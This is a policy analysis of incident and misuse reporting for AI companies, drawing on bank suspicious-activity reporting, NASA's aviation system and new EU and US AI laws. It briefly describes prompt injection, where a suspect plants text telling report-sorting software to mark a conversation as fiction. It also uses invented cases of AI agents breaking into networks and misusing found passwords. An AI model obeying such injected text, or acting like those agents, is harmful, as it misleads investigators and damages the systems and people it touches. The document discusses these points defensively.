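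Selected reports then get a fuller analysis, during which an analyst may phone the person who wrote the report. Staff classify the event under standard headings, remove the names and add the report to a public database.

If each screening took ten minutes, two readings of 100,000 reports would take about 33,000 hours a year, or some 20 full-time analysts. The police could not handle CyberTipline reports that quickly, because they have to identify a suspect, obtain warrants and examine devices, whereas NASA's analysts only have to understand what went wrong. Overlooking one report also does less harm at NASA, since a common hazard will probably appear in others. An authority that collects AI near misses for learning could therefore handle far more reports than one that has to investigate each case.

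### Who receives AI reports now

AI incident reports go to several authorities, most of them new to the work.

| Receiver | What it receives | Staff and counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all of its work |
| National authorities in the EU | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Varies by country |
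| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Critical safety incidents, from developers and the public | First annual report due on 1 January 2027 |
| New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, from 1 January 2027 | None yet |
| US federal agencies | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses | One small testing centre, with help from security agencies |

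The AI Office's staff also draft guidance, negotiate with companies and support European AI research, so only some of them are available to read incident reports. New York has put its office in a department that already supervises banks, including their checks for money laundering. The department's officials will have seen how banks respond to pressure to report, though few will know much about AI agents.

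The US federal process is the least settled. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose and fix incidents. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

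A day later, federal agencies published the guidance that defines a control incident. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents, according to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). Hoefer notes that it sets up channels to the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A company that reads both documents could reasonably wonder whether it has to report, and to whom.

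Michael was still working on standard reporting protocols with the companies in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Including these sectors could increase the number of filers from a handful to thousands.

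NIST's AI testing centre is poorly prepared for that volume. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Companies may be less frank with an agency that answers to politicians. Canada's decision to keep FINTRAC at arm's length from the police suggests one way to protect the agency's independence.

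A good reporting system may not need a large new agency. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments can start small, expand over time and share the work with partners. This is sensible for incident reports, as long as the agency adds staff before the law requires more reports. If a legislature required reports of near misses two years before the agency hired analysts to review them, the agency would start with a backlog it might never clear.

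### Duplicate reports and single entry points

Suppose a US developer's AI agent breaks into the networks of a hospital in France and a company in California. Depending on the harm, the developer might have to report to the AI Office, a French authority, Cal OES and the New York office, and might choose to tell a federal agency. Data protection and cybersecurity laws could require reports to others. Because the deadlines differ, each report would describe what the developer knew on a different day.

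Duplicate reports take up the filer's time, and someone who adds up the authorities' totals could count one incident five times. Each authority might also assume that another is handling the case. But a second recipient is useful if the first overlooks a report or has reasons to keep quiet about it.

Lawmakers have already tried to reduce duplicate reporting. Under the EU AI Act, providers of some high-risk systems who already report under equivalent EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. Those standards do not have to require a report to California, so the state could receive fewer duplicates but also less information.

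With a single entry point, a company would file once and the system would forward the report to every authority entitled to it. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 for incidents that firms now report separately under EU cybersecurity, data protection and financial rules. For AI, every copy of a report would need the same incident number so that authorities could recognise duplicates.

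One shared portal is also a single point of failure. An agency can lose part of its filing system without warning, as happened when an intrusion made FinCEN shut down systems in November 2026. A portal holding reports of unrepaired AI weaknesses would also attract attackers. It would need a backup telephone line, and it should send each authority only what that authority needs. A data protection office, for example, may need to know whose records an AI agent copied but not how the agent got past its safeguards.

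### A triage body between AI companies and the police

None of the authorities in the table exists to receive reports about dangerous users. AI companies send those reports directly to the police, except for child-abuse reports, which go to the CyberTipline. Some commentators want an intermediary between the companies and the police. As Diab describes the proposal, companies would report worrying conversations to an independent digital safety commission, whose trained threat assessors would decide what to pass on. FINTRAC is one precedent for such a body.

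Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable than if companies made them alone. But he objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations, and that the assessors would have only fragments of text, without the context of the person's circumstances.

The assessors would have more than fragments if they could look up other records. In the earlier illustration, a check of police records raised precision from 6.7% to 64%. A triage body with access to such records would know much more than the company, but without access it would mostly add delay. Access would also let one body hold both private conversations and police files, so it would need strict rules on how long it keeps reports it does not pass on.

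Diab's point about scanning is harder to answer. A triage body does not itself require new scanning, and the amount of scanning might not change if companies had to report only what their staff had already found. But if companies had to search for dangerous users, a triage body would not make that search less intrusive.

Volume would determine whether the body could do its job. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI makes roughly 800 referrals a year. If each took an assessor one working day, four assessors could handle them. If a vague legal duty multiplied referrals by 50, the body would need about 190 assessors or have to pass cases on after a brief look.

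In the United States, the triage body might also face the same legal problem as NCMEC. If it told companies which conversations to look for, defendants could argue that the companies had searched on the government's behalf. In any country, a company should still phone the police in an emergency and send the triage body a copy of its report.

### AI-assisted sorting

Software already does some of the sorting. Grossman and colleagues describe companies that help police compare new CyberTipline reports with old ones, match similar profile pictures and rank the results. Language models could also translate reports, extract account names and group reports about the same scam. These tasks carry little risk because staff can check the results and no report disappears.

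Ranking is riskier, since staff may never read the reports a model puts at the bottom. A model trained on past cases learns from the reports that officers chose to investigate. Officers told the researchers that they prioritised names they recognised, such as registered sex offenders, and people in positions of trust, such as teachers. The model would probably do the same, and it would have little chance to learn from unopened single-image reports about unknown offenders.

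Misuse reports also contain text that the suspect wrote. A user who expects to be reported could add a message telling any software that reads the conversation to classify it as fiction. This technique, called prompt injection, already works against some AI agents. Companies could also distort the ranking by having their models write reports in the style that scores highest.

An agency can look for such failures by reading some low-ranked reports at random. Suppose staff in the opening example read the top 900 reports each month and a random 100 of the other 9,100. If the top 900 contain 80% of the real cases, the random sample will contain about three more over a year. If the ranking is no better than chance, it will contain about 13. The sample is too small to measure the model's accuracy precisely, but it would reveal a serious breakdown within a year or so.

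If an AI authority bought its sorting model from a company it supervises, the model would rank reports about that company's failures and might share the weakness that a report describes. While incident reports are few, the authority can avoid both problems by having people read all of them. If it later needs a ranking, it could use models from two competing companies and have staff read every report on which the models disagree.

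## Feedback to filers and measuring whether reports are useful

A bank knows how many suspicious activity reports (SARs) it has filed, but it seldom learns which of them helped an investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* (2013) compares this to a baseball player who bats 500 times in a season and hears only how often he swung. Without results, compliance staff can't tell whether a new detection rule has improved their reports or only produced more of them. Examiners can't tell either, so they check what is visible at filing, such as whether the writing is clear and the narrative covers who did what. Banks then focus on passing those checks.

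A bank that doesn't learn what came of its reports can also mistake its own assumptions for evidence. Suppose it treats payments to a certain country as high-risk, so its staff report any they cannot explain but let similar payments to other countries pass. By year's end the country accounts for many SARs, which seems to confirm the risk. Only investigators could tell the bank whether those customers were criminals more often than others. An AI company could make the same mistake if its classifier flagged a group's slang, because more flags would lead to more reports about that group.

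### What US agencies tell banks

In 2019, GAO found that banks wanted to know how useful their own reports had been. FinCEN had begun telling some of them in 2017. A few law enforcement agencies also gave briefings, but irregularly and to relatively few institutions. FinCEN released overall figures mostly ad hoc, for example in speeches.

Congress responded with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires the Justice Department to compile yearly statistics on how often reports lead to steps such as subpoenas, how long after filing investigators use them, and the number of related arrests and convictions. FinCEN must publish analyses of criminal trends and, "to the extent practicable", periodically tell each institution which of its SARs proved useful.

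The Justice Department's first report, in January 2022, had none of the new statistics, and GAO found that August that no agency had supplied them. Officials explained that they may read more than 100 reports for one investigation and their case systems do not record which evidence came from which report. Prosecutors also keep SARs out of court filings because the reports are secret by law. Searching the files at the end of every case would cost too much.

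Criminal investigators at the IRS and the Secret Service both had some relevant data, but neither group replied to the department's email. The IRS employee who handled such requests had left, and Secret Service officials said they knew of no request. The department had no plan for following up.

Progress since then has been uneven. The Justice Department surveyed its agencies about what they could record and brought in its chief statistician, and its second report contained more statistics, according to GAO. That report goes to the Treasury but not necessarily to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026). FinCEN has published more than a dozen trend analyses, but its 2026 budget request still listed an office meant to deal with individual institutions as a task to complete. In 2025, the Justice Department also closed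 a task-force programme that had been building a government-wide database of case outcomes, GAO reports.

The most direct new effort is CI-FIRST, a programme the IRS announced in March 2025 to give banks "quantifiable results" on how its investigators use SARs (CPA Practice Advisor, *Bank Secrecy Act Data Key to IRS-CI Cracking Many Financial Crime Cases*). The figures the IRS (2026) released the following February cover its investigators' use of reports, but not whether banks' reports have improved.

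The lack of good statistics also affects lawmaking. In June 2026, two chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked FinCEN to clarify which SARs it does not need. They argued that most SARs go unused by applying the Bank Policy Institute's 4% follow-up figure for 2017 to the SARs filed in 2025.

FinCEN's director told Congress in July that banks should not spend money reporting activity "of little to no value to law enforcement" (Gacki 2026, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*). The statement described a proposed rule that would shift the focus of banks' anti-laundering programmes from technical compliance to effectiveness, but it did not mention feedback to individual banks. Without that feedback, examiners will find it hard to judge effectiveness and may go back to checking paperwork.

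### Alerts, named requests and joint groups

Banks do receive more general feedback. FinCEN's alerts describe typologies, the typical patterns of a crime and their warning signs. Recent subjects include deepfake fraud, sextortion and oil smuggling. Compliance staff can learn from an alert what to look for, but not whether their past reports on the subject were useful.

Requests about named suspects, such as those under section 314(a), are more specific and also let a bank test its own monitoring. If investigators ask about a customer the bank never reported, its staff can check whether they missed something.

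FinCEN also writes to institutions whose reports contributed to cases nominated for its annual awards. In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, 1,414 institutions, or about 0.4% of registered filers, had supplied such reports. The letters are good for morale, but they cover only successes, so a bank can't use them to work out which reports to stop filing.

Filers and authorities work most closely in joint groups. The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) brings law enforcement together with more than 40 financial institutions. Some members meet weekly to help with live investigations, while others study new threats and write alerts. By 2018 they had written 33, and institutions outside the group had filed SARs based on them. Australia's Fintel Alliance goes further by seating bank and government analysts together. Canadian groups cannot share sensitive details of investigations,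 so they develop lists of warning signs instead.

The evidence that these methods improve reports is thin. The Fintel Alliance credits its project on child exploitation with arrests, the rescue of children and a large rise in reports on the subject. But the alliance was assessing its own work, and a rise in reports doesn't show that the average report got better.

The UK provides better evidence, because its financial intelligence unit once cut back on feedback. It moved staff from outreach to processing to handle a high volume of SARs, and officials told GAO that the quality of SARs then fell. International evaluators concluded in 2018 that the lack of feedback seemed to have badly damaged the relevance and value of UK reports. Neither judgement is based on a published before-and-after measurement, and the high volume could have lowered quality by itself. But the officials' account is more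 credible because they were describing their own mistake.

Feedback also has to reach the people who write the reports. In a survey by the UK unit, about 95% of respondents found its various forms of contact at least somewhat useful, but only 30% had read one of its recent publications.

### Replies and sample grades for AI companies

The number of filers limits how personal feedback can be. Canada has 82 federally regulated banks, while one of several US bank regulators supervised 3,122 institutions at the end of 2021. FinCEN officials told GAO that they could not practically meet one to one with every institution. Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, so an AI authority could know all of them.

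The authority could reply to every report of a grave incident. The reply should explain what the authority did with the report and which missing facts would have helped. In the invented case of the agent that cancelled a clinic's saline order, the authority might write that it had warned four other developers about the password filter, and that it could have warned them a day sooner if the report had named the filter's version. The company would then know to include the version next time.

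Police cannot reply as freely to a misuse report, because a reply would tell a company whether they are investigating one of its users. Even "we cannot comment" reveals this if they write it only when a case is open. They could instead reply about many reports at once. For example, they might tell a company that of its last 60 referrals, six led to an intervention, 14 concerned people they already knew about, 35 needed no action and five were still open. Bloomberg Law proposed a similar system for banks, with an overall hit rate for each institution and type of crime but no verdict on each SAR. The groups have to be large enough to hide individuals. If only one referral concerned a threat to a school, a separate figure for schools would reveal the outcome for that person.

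When there are too many reports to answer individually, the authority could grade a random sample. If two readers each spent half an hour on each of 100 reports from a company, checking whether the facts are complete and whether the report could change a decision, the work would take 100 hours. Doing this twice a year for ten companies would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. It would avoid the main difficulty at the Justice Department, which was tracing the use of every report through years of case files.

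A company needs both grades on its reports and results from investigations. Grades are quick to produce, but if they were the only feedback, the company could go back to polishing paperwork. Results may take years, which is too late to correct this year's mistakes.

### Warnings and promised fixes

A report can also help companies that were not involved in the incident. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls founding the AI Incident Database because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor writes that, years later, the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale still does not exist. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near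 misses.

McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents. Governments have long experience of collecting and sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and this provokes less opposition than collecting evidence of harm that could be used in lawsuits. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting. Beginning with security incidents would cover agents that break into other systems but leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

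A warning should describe the weakness and how to check for it, usually without naming the company that reported it. With so few developers, competitors may guess the name anyway. The company could therefore check the draft for trade secrets, by a short deadline so that it can't delay the warning. The authority should first send the warning privately to developers who can fix the weakness, since attackers will read anything it publishes.

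The authority also needs to check whether companies make the fixes they promise. It could list each promise, its due date and the evidence that the company has kept it. GAO's follow-up with FinCEN shows why the evidence matters. In 2019, GAO recommended that FinCEN review options for giving institutions regular, specific feedback. GAO later marked this "Closed – Implemented", partly because FinCEN planned to set up the office for individual institutions, which was still only a plan years later. The closure was fair because GAO had asked only for a review of options. An AI authority should define a fix by its result, such as "the agent no longer uses passwords it finds", so that a plan does not count as completion.

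Testing a fix can take dozens of runs. Suppose an agent misused passwords in 5% of test runs before the fix. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 36% chance that 20 new runs would all be clean, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. With 60 runs, the chance falls to just under 5%. The authority should also vary the test, because a developer could otherwise block one familiar scenario without fixing the underlying fault.

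### When feedback misleads filers

Feedback takes staff away from reading reports, and a busy agency will be tempted to cut it, as the UK unit did. But if feedback leads filers to send better reports, it can make up for the lost reading time. Suppose an overloaded agency reads 1,000 reports a month and 10% of them concern a real danger, so it finds 100 cases. If it spends a tenth of its staff time on feedback, it can read only 900 reports. It will still find 100 cases if the share that concern a real danger rises to 11.1%, and it will find more if the share rises further.

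Feedback can also mislead filers. If a company learns that investigators rarely use a certain type of report, it may stop filing that type, even if the reports are valuable and investigators simply have no good way to find them. SARs on human trafficking may have had this problem before the form had a category for them. Before an authority discourages a type of report, it should read a sample to find out why investigators rarely use it.

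Detailed feedback about misuse could help dangerous users if it leaked or the authority published it. A list of phrases that lead to useful reports would show them which phrases to avoid. The authority could more safely publish totals, such as the number of reports, the share with complete facts, the number of warnings sent and the number of promised fixes that are overdue.

### What makes a report useful

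As with SARs, the best test of an AI report's usefulness is whether it changed a decision, for example by leading someone to open a case, warn a developer or drop a suspect.

Many official figures don't meet this test. The IRS says its investigators searched financial reports in 94% of their cases, and that cases using the reports had a 98% conviction rate. It gives no rate for cases without reports, so the figure doesn't show that the reports made a conviction more likely. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique of the US system, repeats a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI found the database a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address, and compares this to using a phone book. The comparison is fair only if the agents could easily have found the address elsewhere.

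The person reading a report is the best judge of whether it is useful, at the time of reading. They could tick a box on a form to record whether the report opened a case, changed a step in an existing one, confirmed something known or made no difference. This takes seconds, and it may be impossible to reconstruct the answer years later. If 100 reports reveal a network only when someone reads them together, the reader can mark the whole group as useful.

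### Estimating precision and recall

Suppose AI companies file 2,000 reports in a year, and readers mark 400 as useful. Precision is 400 / 2,000, or 20%. To estimate recall, someone also has to examine events that the companies recorded but did not report. Suppose there are 200,000 of these, and auditors draw 1,000 at random and find five that should have been filed. That is 0.5% of the sample, which suggests about 1,000 missed cases among the 200,000. Recall is then

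400 / (400 + 1,000) ≈ 29%.

The auditors must judge the five events by the same standard as the 400 reports. If they also count events that met the legal trigger but would not have changed anyone's decision, they will overstate the number of misses.

An estimate based on five misses is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 325 to 2,330, which puts recall between 15% and 55%. The audit shows that the companies miss many cases, but its figures are too imprecise to rank one company against another. If auditors examined 10,000 events and found 50 misses, the range for recall would narrow to 23% to 35%, but the audit would take ten times as much work.

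Auditors can estimate the number of misses more accurately from the same sample size if they know where misses are likely. Suppose a company's staff looked at 10,000 of the unfiled events before closing them, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 misses. If the auditors take half their sample from this group and half from the other 190,000 events, and weight each half by the size of its group, the typical error in the estimate falls from about 450 to about 300. They still have to sample the larger group, because otherwise the company could hide cases by never reviewing them.

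Misses are so rare that even a few auditor errors can distort the count. If auditors wrongly judge one event in 500 to be reportable, those errors will account for about two of the five apparent misses. A second auditor should therefore check every event the first judges reportable, preferably without knowing the first one's verdict. A misuse sample would also expose the conversations of hundreds of harmless people, so the company should remove names and account details before the auditors read them.

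### Why counts mislead

The table shows what might happen in the following year if the number of cases worth reporting stays at 1,400.

| What the companies do | Reports filed | Useful reports | Missed cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 2,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 20% | 29% |
| File on weaker suspicion | 8,000 | 480 | 920 | 6% | 34% |
| File only the clearest cases | 500 | 250 | 1,150 | 50% | 18% |
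| Judge cases better | 2,000 | 800 | 600 | 40% | 57% |

The number of reports is misleading on its own. It rose sharply when the companies filed on weaker suspicion, although they caught just 80 more cases, and it stayed the same when better judgement doubled the number of useful reports. Precision alone is misleading too, because it is highest when the companies miss the most cases. The number of cases worth reporting can also change, so a fall in reports might mean that AI systems have become safer or that companies have become less willing to report.

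### Incidents that outsiders reveal

An audit of recorded events misses incidents that a company's monitoring never recorded, but victims, researchers or journalists sometimes find them. When an outsider reveals a serious incident, the authority can check whether the company had already reported it.

Suppose outsiders reveal 30 reportable incidents in a year, and the company had already reported 12 of them. Its estimated recall is 12 / 30, or 40%. If the company filed 60 valid incident reports in all, there were about 60 / 0.4, or 150, incidents, and it did not report about 90 of them.

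The method assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find the incidents a company reports than the ones it doesn't. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers is easier for both the company and outsiders to notice than one that copies files inside its developer's network, so the 40% estimate is probably too high. The authority must also leave out reports that a company filed because it knew a story was about to appear.

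Even one incident that outsiders allege and the company did not report, as in the RubyGems case, is worth following up. The authority should ask whether the company's logs contain the event and whether anyone there looked at it. If staff saw it and decided not to file, the authority needs to clarify the reporting trigger or challenge their judgement. If the company has no record of it, the company needs better monitoring, because a clearer trigger would not have helped.

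## Penalties, safe harbours and audits

In October 2026, the US government fined Bank of America $1.21 billion, mainly because the bank had not reported more than $5 billion of suspicious activity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of America fined US$1.2 billion by U.S. government* (2026). Six months earlier, the Treasury had proposed to stop punishing banks for minor compliance failures. Legislators who write reporting duties for AI companies also have to decide which failures to penalize. Besides imposing fines, they can protect a company that decides not to file, shield it from lawsuits when it does file, charge it for useless reports, or have outsiders check what it left out.

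### The October 2025 guidance

The Treasury and the banking regulators began easing the rules in October 2025 with guidance that answered four questions about suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN wanted banks to stop spending money on work that gave investigators nothing useful. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the guidance clarified existing duties and created no new ones. It confirmed that a deposit just under $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. The rest dealt with paperwork. Banks need not document a decision not to file, or carry out a separate review to check whether reported activity is continuing, according to RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

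Requiring paperwork for unreported cases makes filing cheaper by comparison. In the earlier example, a report costs $200 and the expected fine for missing a guilty customer is $50,000, so the bank reports anyone with more than a 0.4% chance of being guilty. If a written explanation for not filing costs $50 of staff time, filing costs only $150 more than not filing, and the threshold falls to 0.3%. If the explanation cost as much as the report, the bank would have no reason to leave any case unreported.

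Dropping the paperwork should therefore reduce defensive filing a little. But if a customer is later convicted of fraud, a bank with no record has nothing to show an examiner who asks why it didn't report them. Regulators did not promise to accept the bank's judgement in such cases, so cautious banks may well keep writing down why they didn't file.

It is too early to see the guidance's effect in the totals. FinCEN's count of 4.8 million SARs covers a fiscal year that ended nine days before the guidance appeared. The 8% rise that Forvis Mazars found for calendar 2025 includes less than three months with the guidance in place. A better test would separate the reports by type. If the guidance works, banks should file fewer reports about deposits just under $10,000 and fewer follow-up reports, but no fewer about fraud. Follow-ups make up about 15% of filings, so if banks dropped a third of them,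 the total would fall by about 5%. New software at one or two of the largest banks could hide a change of that size.

### FinCEN's proposed rule

FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 would limit when regulators can punish a bank over its compliance programme. FinCEN (2026) accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. A bank would first have to establish a sound programme, with independent tests, a responsible officer, staff training and controls based on its own risk assessment. Regulators could then take major action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry the programme out. An isolated or technical lapse would not qualify, but monitoring software that misses a material volume of transactions might, as might managers who keep ignoring warnings.

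Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a major supervisory action and consider its views, though they could shorten the period to deal with an unsafe practice. When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider how far a bank had given investigators "highly useful information" or used tools such as AI effectively.

These rules were still proposals in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) appeared. The Federal Reserve did not join the other regulators' proposals in April but published a similar one in July. FinCEN plans to put the final rule into effect 12 months after issuing it, so banks could not rely on it before late 2027.

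The protection limits only actions based on the programme rule, so FinCEN could apparently still penalise a bank under the separate rule that requires SARs. Examiners could also still make informal comments without notifying FinCEN, so they could keep questioning individual unreported cases. The proposal counts such comments among the warnings that a bank ignores at its own risk. Fear of examiners drives much of the defensive filing, so a compliance officer may notice little difference.

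Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear*, a compliance adviser's commentary, objects that terms such as "reasonably designed" and "in all material respects" are imprecise. FinCEN also asks the public whether "significant or systemic failure" needs clarifying. The commentary warns that examiners who have to wait for a systemic failure will find it harder to step in early, because compliance programmes usually decay gradually, through understaffing and problems that many people see but nobody fixes.

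Both criticisms are reasonable, and the vagueness could defeat the purpose of the reform. A bank that can't tell which lapses count as systemic will be tempted to treat them all as systemic and keep filing as before.

Giving banks credit for useful information could even increase the number of reports. Suppose each useful report earned a bank goodwill worth $50,000. Filing would then pay whenever the chance of guilt exceeded 200 / 100,000, or 0.2%, half the earlier cut-off, because the bank would face no penalty for useless reports. FinCEN could avoid this by rewarding the share of a bank's reports that prove useful instead of the number. But banks seldom learn which of their reports were useful, and Compliance Alliance points out that banks cannot control whether investigators use a report well.

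The Bank of America case is an example of a failure that regulators consider serious. The bank admitted that it had wilfully failed to maintain an adequate programme, carry out checks on accounts held for foreign banks, and file SARs, according to *FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures* (2026). The Treasury found that the bank had relied too heavily on inquiries from police and other financial institutions instead of its own controls. According to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* (2026), FinCEN credited $750 million of its penalty to another regulator's fine for the same weak programme, so the two amounts overlap. The proposed rule would probably have allowed both penalties.

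FinCEN lists only three penalties like this for fiscal 2025, among some 335,000 registered filers, but they totalled more than $1.3 billion. A compliance officer who reads about Bank of America's fine may remember its size better than how rare such fines are, and file more reports as a result.

### How each lever changes the filer's choice

The table compares five levers. Their effects are inferred from the filing cut-off, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

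| Lever | Over-filing | Under-filing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for one missed report | Increases, because weak cases become worth filing | Decreases for reports about others, but self-reports need a very large fine |
| Penalty for a failed system | Decreases, because one weak case hardly matters | Decreases if the failure is large, but slow decay may go unpunished |
| Protection for documented decisions not to file | Decreases | Increases if paperwork replaces judgement |
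| Immunity for filing | Increases for reports about others | Decreases, especially for self-reports |
| Charge or sanction for worthless filings | Decreases | Increases if honest but doubtful reports count as worthless |

A penalty for a failed reporting system works best if the regulator defines failure in advance. Suppose it draws 200 unreported cases from a bank's files each year and fines the bank only if more than ten of them should have been reported. The bank would be fined in fewer than one year in 300 if 2% of its unreported cases should have been reported, and in about 99 years out of 100 if 10% should have been. Leaving one more weak case unreported barely changes either figure, so the bank gains almost nothing by filing it.

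This test could also leave a single grave omission unpunished. If an AI company's staff read a detailed plan for an attack and did nothing, the company could still be well within its allowance. A law could keep a separate penalty for failing to report cases that staff had recognised as serious.

**Protecting decisions not to file** means that the regulator judges them only by whether they were reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if the customer later turns out to be guilty. Banks can then close weak cases without worrying about what emerges later. But a language model can write a plausible reason for closing any case, so the protection should apply only if the record lists the evidence that a named person examined, and it should lapse if that evidence clearly supported filing. The October 2025 guidance, by contrast, did not require banks to keep a record of these decisions,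 but it gave them no protection.

US law gives banks immunity from lawsuits over suspicious activity reports (SARs), although courts disagree about its limits. One federal appeals court held in 1997 that the bank must have suspected the customer in good faith, and another held in 1999 that good faith is not required. Unconditional immunity removes one of the few consequences a company faces for reporting an innocent person. For misuse reports, lawmakers could limit immunity to cases in which an employee had read the conversation and written down the grounds for suspicion. A company that forwarded raw alerts could then be sued over them.

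The simplest way to charge for reports is the flat fee per report that Takáts proposed. Sanctioning every false report would be much harsher. In the earlier example of users planning attacks, only 6.7% of the company's reports were correct even after human review, so it would be sanctioned for 14 of every 15 reports. Regulators could more sensibly punish companies for not doing the work, for instance when samples of their reports repeatedly contain blank fields or conversations that nobody read. Incident reports should carry no charge, because the main problem there is underreporting.

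### Penalties and secrecy under the AI laws

The EU, California and New York all allow fines for failing to report an incident, but the amounts differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine | Secrecy of reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
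| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Exempt from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets |

The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. In the earlier example, a company with a 5% chance of being caught would report its own incident only if the fine exceeded about $8 million. The EU's maximum is far above that, but California's and New York's maximum fines are below it, even New York's for a repeat violation. Prosecutors might find several violations in one incident, but they would need at least nine at California's rate to exceed $8 million.

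California's fine also applies only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have to report too, but they face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

These are maximums, and actual fines may be much lower. The high EU limit will influence companies only if they expect the AI Office to discover and punish failures to report incidents.

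Keeping reports secret makes filing less risky for companies, but immunity would reduce the risk further. Under SB 53, a journalist cannot obtain an incident report through a public-records request, but California officials may share it with other state agencies and the federal government. None of the three laws bars officials from using a report against the company that filed it. Someone harmed in the incident could also ask a court to make the company produce its logs. Banks are in a similar position, because the secrecy of a SAR does not extend to the facts behind it.

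A law can also punish concealment more heavily than the failure. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive the state's AI incident reports, imposed a $50 million penalty on Swedbank in July 2026 for withholding information during an investigation. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not its anti-money-laundering record. An AI company that expected a small fine for an incident and a large one for hiding it would have a good reason to report. The RAISE Act caps penalties at $3 million, so the two fines could not differ by much.

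### Safe harbours for AI developers

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting" of AI incidents. A safe harbour would reduce the extra risk that a company takes on by reporting. It may not be enough alone, because a regulator can waive its own penalties but cannot stop customers from leaving.

The company in the earlier example faces $400,000 of extra exposure if it reports its own incident. Suppose $250,000 of this comes from regulators and the rest from lawsuits and lost business. The table shows what happens if the government introduces a safe harbour, raises the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, or does both.

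| Policy | Expected penalty for silence | Cost of reporting | Company's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50,000 | $400,200 | Stay silent |
| Safe harbour only | $50,000 | $150,200 | Stay silent |
| Better detection only | $200,000 | $400,200 | Stay silent |
| Both | $200,000 | $150,200 | Report |

Indian government advisers recommended in January 2025 that a national database of AI incidents should not begin as a tool for punishing those who report, and the guidelines that India published that November also include plans for a database. Separating reports from punishment should make companies more candid. But if a developer faces no penalty for silence and gains nothing by reporting, it saves money by staying silent whenever a report would cost it anything.

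The US aviation regulator waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the past five years, and the regulator can still record that a violation took place. This helps explain why so many people report their own mistakes to a voluntary system.

One objection to safe harbours is that they excuse negligence. A developer could skip an expensive safeguard and, if its agent then broke into somebody's network, escape the fine by reporting the incident promptly. If it could count on this, it would have less reason to pay for the safeguard. The victims might also find it unjust that filing a report protected the company.

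The objection is strongest against complete immunity. A narrower rule would bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. Victims would keep their right to sue. As in aviation, the protection could exclude deliberate conduct and repeat violations, and a company could lose it by failing to make a fix it had promised. Each exclusion makes the safe harbour fairer but less attractive to companies, because a company that has just discovered an incident may not know whether an investigator will call its conduct careless.

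A pilot safe harbour could start with near misses. They have usually harmed nobody, so excusing some carelessness does little harm, and companies currently have the least reason to report them. It should protect a company only if the company files before learning that an outsider is about to reveal the event. After two years, the authority could check whether companies were reporting more near misses in enough detail to act on, and whether outsiders were still revealing events that companies had not reported. With so few developers, the result would be suggestive at best, and companies might have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

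### Checking decisions not to file

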